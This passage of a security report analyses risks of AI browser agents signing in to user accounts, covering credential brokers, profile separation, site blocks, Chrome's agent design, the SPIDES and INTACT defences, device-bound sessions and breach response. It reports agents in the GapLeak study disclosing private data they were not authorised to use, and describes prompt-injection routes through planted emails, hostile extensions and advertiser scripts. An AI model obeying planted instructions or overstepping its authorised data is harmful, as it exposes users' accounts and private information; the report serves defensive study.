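Claude receives the title, username and web addresses of the approved login, but not the password. The approval takes place in a separate app, where web pages and other extensions can't click on it. The keys also address a weakness that ClaudeBleed exposed in Anthropic's extension, because 1Password is designed on the assumption that any extension may try to contact it, and it rejects those that can't prove they belong to a session.

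But the keys prove only that the request came from Claude. If a planted email or another extension gave Claude its task, the request would still come from Claude, and the user's approval would be the main remaining protection. The approval prompt shows the login and a reason Claude supplied. A misled agent could ask for the Amazon login to "check an order" and then do something else with the account.

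One approval may also cover more than one sign-in. The extension keeps the login for the whole session, and Engadget reports that Claude can work across several sites without a prompt at each step. The nine-hour limit is longer than most working days, so it matters mainly if a task never ends properly.

### What a broker leaves open

1Password lists four risks that it accepts. Malware already running on the Mac can interfere with the process. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, though the user would still have to approve them. Once 1Password submits a login, it cannot control what the website or any script on the page does with that login. It also cannot control what Claude does in the session after sign-in.

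Claude stops reading during the fill, but other extensions' content scripts keep running, so the invented browser's four extensions with access to all sites could still read the password. A broker hides the password only from the agent, so it doesn't replace a review of the extensions.

The session is the larger problem for accounts, because destroying the copy of the password doesn't sign Claude out of the website. With the vault closed and no extension able to command the agent, the invented browser had 40 routes. If the user approves a sign-in to a ninth account, the number rises to 5 × 9 = 45, still far fewer than the 600 with the vault open. But if the user approves one new account a week and never signs out, the agent can reach 18 accounts through 90 routes after ten weeks.

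Since August 25, 1Password for Claude has also supported some logins that use another company's account, such as "Sign in with Google". The user should check what else that account opens, because the agent may end up logged in to the account provider as well as the site it was visiting.

An agent can disclose private data from an account without seeing a password, as *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows. The study tested agents on ordinary web forms, such as a request to return a product. The user gave the agent a summary that lacked one required detail. The agent could find that detail in records the user hadn't authorised it to use, such as the order history in a signed-in account. The form's help text encouraged extra information but contained no planted instructions.

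The researchers tested three agent frameworks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and measured an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37%. Some agents gave the website payment details or relatives' names. In a job application test, three models made up an email address instead, which disclosed nothing but made the application fail.

GapLeak is evidence about the risk that remains after sign-in, when the agent can read everything in the account and has a form to complete. It involved no password manager, and its "vault pages" contain documents, so it doesn't test whether a broker can hide a password.

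Written rules may do little to stop an agent from disclosing information. Cheong and colleagues told agents which sources they could use and to leave other fields blank. The agents still disclosed unauthorised information in 77% of the tasks they completed, and only 30% of tasks succeeded. A check that removed unauthorised information just before submission eliminated more than 96% of the disclosures without lowering the success rate further. However, the researchers had defined in advance which fields each task needed, and a real browser would have to work that out for every new form.

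### How other brokers differ

1Password released an earlier broker in October 2025 for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025) describes it as an open beta for business customers. The user could approve a sign-in from a phone or computer, and a log recorded when and where the agent used each login. As in the later version, the 1Password extension received the login over an encrypted channel only when the agent needed it, according to 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*.

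The main difference is that a Browserbase agent uses a browser on a remote computer, away from the sessions and extensions in the user's own browser. A hostile ad blocker on the user's laptop therefore can't read a password that 1Password fills there. But the signed-in session is then on another company's computer, and the user may find it harder to notice what the agent does with it.

Bitwarden's more general approach is *Agent Access*, an open protocol that sends a login from a password manager to a remote system through an encrypted tunnel, without exposing the rest of the vault. The receiving program gets the login, so whether the agent can see it depends on how a developer builds that program. Bitwarden also supports OneCLI, a gateway that adds secret keys to an agent's requests to online services so that the agent never handles the keys. TechIntelPro reported at the launch that the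 software was an early version for developers and not for production use. For ordinary people, it isn't yet a substitute for 1Password's browser integration.

The Phi browser's *Agent Password Manager* lets users approve an agent's access for a limited time or until they revoke it. One switch allows any agent to use every saved login without asking. By default, the vault stays unlocked until the browser restarts, which could be weeks for someone who rarely closes it.

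| Broker | Where the agent works | Approval | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The user's own browser | In the desktop app, for each session | Until the session ends, nine hours at most |
| 1Password with Browserbase | A remote browser | On a phone or computer | Logins delivered when needed |
| Bitwarden Agent Access | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
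| Phi | The Phi browser | In Phi; standing approvals possible | A fixed time, or until revoked |

Phi is the most convenient for someone who runs the same task every morning, but with a standing approval, nobody checks the request, even when a planted instruction causes it. A reviewer should list each standing approval next to the account it opens. The switch that allows access to all passwords should stay off, since it lets the agent reach every account with a saved login.

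All these designs protect the password better than they protect the account. Bitwarden makes the same point about agents in signed-in sessions, where the concern is what they can do with the user's existing access.

### Whether to keep a password manager at all

CERT/CC suggests that people worried about clickjacking consider turning off or limiting autofill. 1Password argues that turning off autofill or limiting it would increase the risk for most users, who would reuse weak passwords or copy strong ones into web pages by hand. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument about copying is sound, because a person who pastes a password has to notice a fake address on their own.

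Address matching is even more useful when an agent does the browsing. Suppose a planted email sends the agent to a convincing copy of the user's bank. The password manager doesn't offer the bank password there because the page's address doesn't match the one saved in the vault. The check is ordinary code, so persuasive text on the page has no effect on it. However, the check doesn't help if the user has typed the password into the chat, because the agent can then enter it on the fake page without using the manager.

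People can override the check, however. 1Password warns users when they paste a password into a site that doesn't match, and sometimes offers to add the new site to the login. A customer in the clickjacking thread admitted that they usually allow such exceptions without thinking. Users should add a new address only after confirming it another way, such as by typing the bank's known address into the browser. They shouldn't rely on the agent's assessment of the page, since the agent may have read the attacker's text.

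CERT/CC's advice makes more sense for personal details and cards, which address matching can't protect. Someone who rarely shops online loses little by removing their card from autofill. For logins, it is better to keep the manager, turn off automatic sign-in to the vault's website, require confirmation and lock the vault before the agent starts. If the agent has to sign in to a site, a broker that requires the user's approval each time is safer than an unlocked vault or a password in the chat, provided the user signs out of the site afterwards.

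## Separating the agent from accounts and extensions, and containing a breach

Stricter password manager settings protect the vault, but an agent can still use every account where the user is signed in. Other measures limit what the agent can reach. The table starts with measures that work regardless of how the model interprets a page and moves to those that rely more on the judgment of a model or a person.

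| Measure | What enforces it | Where it is available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile or browser | The browser's storage | Any Chrome profile, Brave's AI browsing, the ChatGPT desktop app's browser | Signing in again, and working without extensions |
| Signed-out use | The absence of session cookies | A fresh profile, or ChatGPT's cloud browser before any sign-in | No tasks that need an account |
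| Site blocks | A list in the browser or the agent's software | Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT, Comet | Upkeep of the list |
| Limits for each task | The browser, after a model decides which sites are relevant | Gemini in Chrome | Tasks that stop at an unexpected site |
| User confirmation | The user, often after a model decides to ask | Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT, Comet, Brave | Interruptions |

### A separate profile or browser

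An agent in a new browser profile can't use the sessions in the user's main profile, and extensions installed in the main profile can't run scripts on the pages the agent reads. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts.

The user should leave account sync off in the new profile, because sync can restore the extensions and passwords they wanted to keep out. Passwords saved in Chrome also count as a vault. Google's *The new era of browsing* explains that Gemini can sign in through Google Password Manager if the user permits it.

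Brave automatically creates a separate profile for its agent, but only in Nightly, the test version of its browser. Brave reasons that many users are signed in to a bank or email account in their main profile, so it treats separate storage as a minimum requirement even for early testing. Brave says the agent also can't open pages without HTTPS, which should keep it away from most developer tools on localhost.

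The ChatGPT desktop app's browser doesn't use the Chrome profile either. But OpenAI says that when a task needs a sign-in, ChatGPT may suggest moving to Chrome, where its extension can use an existing session. A user who agrees gives up the separation for that task.

Separation also weakens as the user signs in to more accounts in the agent's profile. Brave keeps this profile after the agent's window closes, so those sign-ins can last until the user clears them. A monthly check of the profile would find these accounts.

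A separate profile runs on the same computer, so an agent that can open local files may still do so. It also doesn't isolate the user's account with the AI company. In Weizman's attack on Claude Dispatch, an extension in one browser sent tasks to an agent on another computer through a shared Claude account.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude in Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert code into web pages. This ability is much less dangerous in a browser profile with one unimportant account.

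### Signed-out use

An agent that isn't logged in to any accounts can still compare prices, read documentation or look up train times. A malicious page can mislead it, but the agent can't open the user's mail or order anything from the user's account.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode in which the agent didn't use existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The mode ended when Atlas did, but a fresh browser profile has the same effect. So does ChatGPT's cloud browser until the user signs in to a site there.

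Private information can still enter a signed-out browser through the chat. If the user pastes in a contract, the agent could encounter a planted instruction to send it elsewhere. An agent may also remember facts from earlier work. According to OpenAI, its agent Codex can use saved memories while it works in Chrome unless the user turns them off.

### Blocking the agent on chosen sites

A site block checks each address against a list before the agent opens the page. Planted text can't stop the software from making this check.

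Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page describes how organisations can set lists of allowed and blocked addresses for Gemini's auto browse. It also describes auto browse as unavailable to managed users, but Google has since opened it to eligible Workspace customers in the United States, so administrators should set the lists now.

Anthropic offers similar lists to Team and Enterprise customers. In organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude in Chrome is off by default. If an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default site setting. ChatGPT's desktop and cloud browsers normally ask before using a new site, and users can allow or block each one.

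A list of allowed sites is usually safer than a list of blocked ones. To keep the agent away from all 120 accounts in the invented browser, the user would have to block 120 sites and the vault's website, then add another site for each new login. An agent that only buys groceries might need three allowed sites. The user will also notice if a site is missing from the allowed list, because the task will fail, while a site missing from the blocked list has no visible effect.

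Site blocks fail when the software doesn't recognise what the agent is opening, as happened with Comet's block on local files and with Google's and Microsoft's blocks on localhost. They also can't prevent an attack within an allowed site, such as one that shares files through Google Drive.

### Google's design for Chrome

A fixed list of permitted sites can't cover every task, so Chrome's security team designed a system that chooses the sites for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the system shortly before auto browse launched in January 2026.

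Suppose the user asks Gemini to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. In the full design, Gemini can read the recipe site and read and act on the grocer's site. It has no access to the user's mail, so an instruction in a comment below the recipe can't send it there.

In Chrome, a component that doesn't see web content decides which sites are relevant, and the browser enforces the decision. When a page embeds a frame from an unrelated origin, the browser hides the frame from the model. Chrome also limits model-written web addresses to known, public ones, which targets the method that leaked a 1Password login from Comet.

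A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action without the unfiltered page text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. But it could still approve a harmful action that seems to suit the task. The check is also unreliable if an extension, rather than the user, supplied the task.

The first version of the design had a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act, so in the grocery example it could also have typed into the recipe site. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reported in August that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but didn't mention whether the separate read-only list had been added. By then, Chrome had also begun tagging background pages the agent had visited in the browser's history. Paying business customers can also apply their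 data leak prevention rules to agents.

Hiding frames does not keep all advertiser content from the agent. Many advertisers run a script that writes directly into the page, and the browser gives that content the page's own origin. Iqbal points out that this content passes Chrome's check, so the agent treats it as the site's own.

Google tests the design with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 to researchers who break through its security boundaries. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so the design is hard to compare with others.

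### Asking the user

Chrome asks for the user's approval at several points, some more dependable than others. It asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. It also asks before the agent signs in through Google Password Manager, whose passwords the model can't access directly. For purchases, messages and other important actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", and an attacker may be able to make such an action look routine.

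ChatGPT's cloud browser has three settings for new sites, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. By default, ChatGPT asks the user every time. It can also approve sites itself after checking their relevance and risk, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. ChatGPT asks separately about consequential actions.

People who see many harmless requests may start to approve them without reading, which is called confirmation fatigue. Brave's help page tells users that repeated requests are normal for sensitive actions and advises them to decline any they didn't expect. This advice is sensible but becomes harder to follow as the requests add up.

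Suppose an agent asks for approval 1.84 times per task, the average in one recent experiment, and the user gives it 20 tasks a day. The user would see about 37 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 came from an attack, the user would see one about every 27 working days, after approving about 1,000 harmless requests.

Users would find an agent's approval requests easier to take seriously if there were fewer of them, as long as the requests still covered the actions that matter. A separate browser profile reduces the number, because an agent with no access to the user's bank never has to ask about transfers.

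### SPIDES

Limiting the agent to certain sites can't stop an attack that stays within one site, such as a product review that leads the agent to post the user's address in a public comment. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual pieces of data instead. In this design, website operators attach two labels to the parts of a page, one recording whether they vouch for the content and the other listing who may receive it.

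| Content on a shop's page | Does the operator vouch for it? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes | Anyone |
| Customer review | No | Anyone |
| Saved card number | Yes | The user and the shop |

At first, the model sees the price but only placeholders for the review and the card number. It can pass a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and it receives the answer as another placeholder. It can also reveal the hidden text, but the harness then applies that text's labels to everything the agent does afterwards.

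Let C be the set of parties that may receive what the agent currently knows, and R the set for a newly revealed item. The new set is

C′ = C ∩ R.

If the agent reveals the card number, C shrinks from everyone to just the user and the shop. If it reveals the review, the harness marks the agent's whole context as untrusted. Both changes last for the rest of the task.

The harness uses these labels to decide which actions can go ahead without the user's approval:

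- On a site the user trusts, the agent can click, navigate or submit a form only if no untrusted text could have influenced it.
- The agent can fill in a field on any site, or act on a site the user doesn't trust, if no untrusted text could have influenced it or if that site may receive the data.
- The agent can never run its own code in a page, which the attack on Claude through Gmail depended on.

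These rules address attacks, but they do not prevent every privacy mistake. If no untrusted text is involved, the rules let the agent type private data into any site, so it could still give a trusted shop more information than a form needs, as agents did in the GapLeak study.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they built, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Twenty-two of the tasks required the agent to move data between sites. In most attacks, once planted instructions reached the main model, the researchers replaced its answer with the attacker's chosen actions. The results therefore measure the effect of the rules around the model more than the model's own resistance to planted instructions.

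| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 0% |

Three of the five models completed fewer tasks with SPIDES. Opus 5.5 completed more, partly because its safety filters had blocked documents with passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid these from the main model. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

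The researchers also tested the control that Wang and colleagues had added to BrowserOS, and 53% to 73% of the attacks succeeded against it. The control misses attacks within a single site and harmful actions that move no data.

SPIDES achieved 0% under favourable assumptions. The researchers labelled the test sites themselves, whereas real websites would have to adopt the labels and keep them accurate. The researchers also assumed that the user would recognise every unsafe request. SPIDES made an average of 1.84 requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for Wang and colleagues' control, so a tired user could undo much of its protection.

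### Checking actions against the structure of the page

Iqbal's design, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element of a page and what a user can do with that element, without needing labels from website operators. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's own records missed 58.7% of the elements that came from third parties.

INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a list of the steps chosen so far, but no text from other elements. If a comment tells the agent to click "Delete account", the model reads it only while deciding what to do with the comment itself, which has nothing to click. The harness rejects any step that an element doesn't support, and it asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

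Iqbal told the model to follow planted instructions, to imitate an agent that an attacker had fully persuaded. Even so, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% when the model planned from the whole page. Each attack that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most have produced a request for the user's consent.

Most of that 12.8% came from attacks that supplied their own controls for the agent to use, such as a text field and a "Continue" button. When a third party's script had placed these controls in the main page, more than 40% of the attacks got past the planner. The planner never copied the data the attacker wanted into the field, but it often proposed clicking the button.

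INTACT would have required consent in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, or about 10%. Each plan covered a single page, so a longer task across several sites could involve more consent requests.

Isolation reduced usefulness only slightly by Iqbal's main measure. On 3.7% of tasks, a model that judged the plans rated only the whole-page plan suitable. That figure may understate the loss, because nobody carried out the plans and the same model wrote and judged them. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the others. For example, a planner that reads one element at a time can't compare prices across a page.

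The delay is a bigger obstacle to everyday use. Planning took a median of 83 seconds with INTACT and 2.5 seconds without it. Iqbal estimates that running the steps in parallel would cut the 83 seconds to 12.5 but hasn't built that version. INTACT added only about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each task.

INTACT assumes that the website is honest and trusts whatever the site delivers. That apparently includes an email in a webmail page or a review in a shop, which are among the starting points in the invented browser. The email's text still couldn't steer the agent towards other buttons, but the agent could follow a link in the email without consent. The design also doesn't cover attacks that span several pages.

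### What these designs assume about extensions

| Design | Treatment of a hostile extension |
|---|---|
| Separate profile with no other extensions | Keeps it out |
| 1Password for Claude | Rejects its requests, but can't stop it from reading a filled password |
| Chrome's agent design | Covers websites, frames and outsiders' text; extension controls are separate |
| SPIDES | Assumes there is none, because it trusts the browser |
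| INTACT | Trusts the browser, and doesn't yet track content that extensions add |

The SPIDES labels are part of the page, which a content script can change, so a hostile extension could mark planted text as trusted. A reviewer therefore cannot use the 0% success rate to judge the risk in a browser with such an extension installed.

Since Chrome 148, administrators of managed Chrome browsers have been able to disable extensions automatically if their risk score is too high, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). The scores come from two security companies, Spin.AI and LayerX. Administrators should check that a score accounts for site access as well as permissions.

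### The effect on the invented browser

| Change | Starting points | Accounts within reach | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 120 | 1,800 |
| Block the agent from the vault and from autofill | 15 | 8 | 120 |
| Use a separate profile with one account and no other extensions | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The second row requires both blocks, because autofill alone would keep all 120 accounts within reach.

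Five routes is also an upper bound. If the one account is with a shop, the agent can't read the user's inbox, calendar or documents, so only product reviews and the public bug tracker remain as starting points. If it is the main mailbox, the agent may also be able to take over the 60 accounts whose passwords can be reset by email, so the user should choose almost any other account.

Even with the new profile, the 32 routes that need no agent remain in the old profile until the user removes or restricts the four extensions with access to all sites.

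### What device-bound sessions stop

Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google developed as a proposed web standard, limits how long a thief can use a stolen session cookie.

When the user signs in, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public one to the site. The private key stays in the computer's security hardware. The site then issues cookies that expire quickly, and renews them only if the browser proves it has the private key. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that a thief can't copy this key. The thief can therefore use a stolen cookie only until it expires, which might be ten minutes at most.

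The feature reached Chrome on Windows in April 2026, and Google began rolling it out on Macs around the same time. It is on by default for Workspace users on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves, so a reviewer can't assume a bank or shop uses it. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in session theft for protected accounts but give no figure.

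The protection doesn't cover misuse inside the user's own browser. If a misled agent opens the mail site there, the browser renews the cookie as usual, and the site accepts the session as valid and on the right device. A hostile extension can also act on the open page, or read each new cookie if it has permission. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) states that the system won't prevent access to a session while the attacker is present on the device. The system also fails if malware has tampered with the browser before the user signs in, because the attacker can then supply their own key.

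### Responding to a suspected breach

The first three steps cut off the attacker's access to the browser and take a few minutes. The last two take longer and should be done on a different device.

1. **Stop the agent.** The user should stop the current task and then disable the agent. If it runs on a remote computer, closing the local browser may not end the task, so the user has to stop it in the vendor's app. They should keep the chat for now, because it may be the best record of what happened.
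2. **Lock the vault.** This applies to both the extension and the desktop app, since one may unlock the other.
3. **Remove the extension.** The user should first write down its identifier and version. If they don't know which extension is responsible, they can disable all of them.
4. **Revoke sessions.** From a clean device, the user should sign out of all devices on each affected account, starting with email. They should also look for changes that outlast a session, such as mail forwarding rules, shared files and new recovery numbers.
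5. **Change passwords from the clean device.** Email comes first again, followed by the password manager's account password and then any login that the agent or extension could have read.

An attacker who knows a password can sign in again after the user revokes the sessions, so it is best to do steps 4 and 5 together for the email account before moving to the next account.

A clean device is one that doesn't have the suspect extension and doesn't sync with the affected browser. A phone is often the easiest choice. The user should sign in again on the affected computer only after removing the extension.

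Some sessions are easy to overlook. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies, which the user has to clear separately. People who used Atlas may still have a file of cookies exported before it closed, an option mentioned in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. According to Google's *DBSC origin trial*, clearing a site's data in Chrome deletes a device-bound session and its key. However, this may not stop a thief who has copied an ordinary cookie.

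Changing all 120 passwords in the invented browser would take six hours at three minutes each. A reliable record of which logins the agent had opened could shorten the work considerably.

### Why logs show the user as the actor

A website's log rarely shows whether the user or an agent took an action. When an agent works in the user's browser, its requests carry the user's cookie and come from the user's network address. The site therefore records that the user read a file or sent a message, even if the agent did so because of an instruction in a stranger's email.

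The agent's own records are more useful, but they differ between products.

| Product | Record | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | A log of steps in the tab, and tags in the browsing history | Doesn't show whose instruction the agent followed |
| OpenAI's Chrome extension | Page text, screenshots and tool calls that became part of the chat | No separate complete record of actions |
| Claude in Chrome | A history of permissions | Shows what the user allowed, which may be broader than what Claude did |
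| Brave's AI browsing | Session logs in the agent's profile | The user can delete them |

The software developer Simon Willison noted that pages the agent visited in Atlas didn't appear in the browsing history, which leaves less evidence for anyone investigating an old incident.

Even a complete list of actions may not reveal an attack, because a task forged by an extension can look like the user's own. An investigator should compare each action with what the user remembers requesting. If the user asked the agent to accept a meeting and the agent opened the vault's website, the mismatch is strong evidence of a planted instruction. An attacker may also delete the evidence, as LayerX's test extension did in ChatGPT, so organisations should copy agent logs to a system that neither the agent nor the browser can change.
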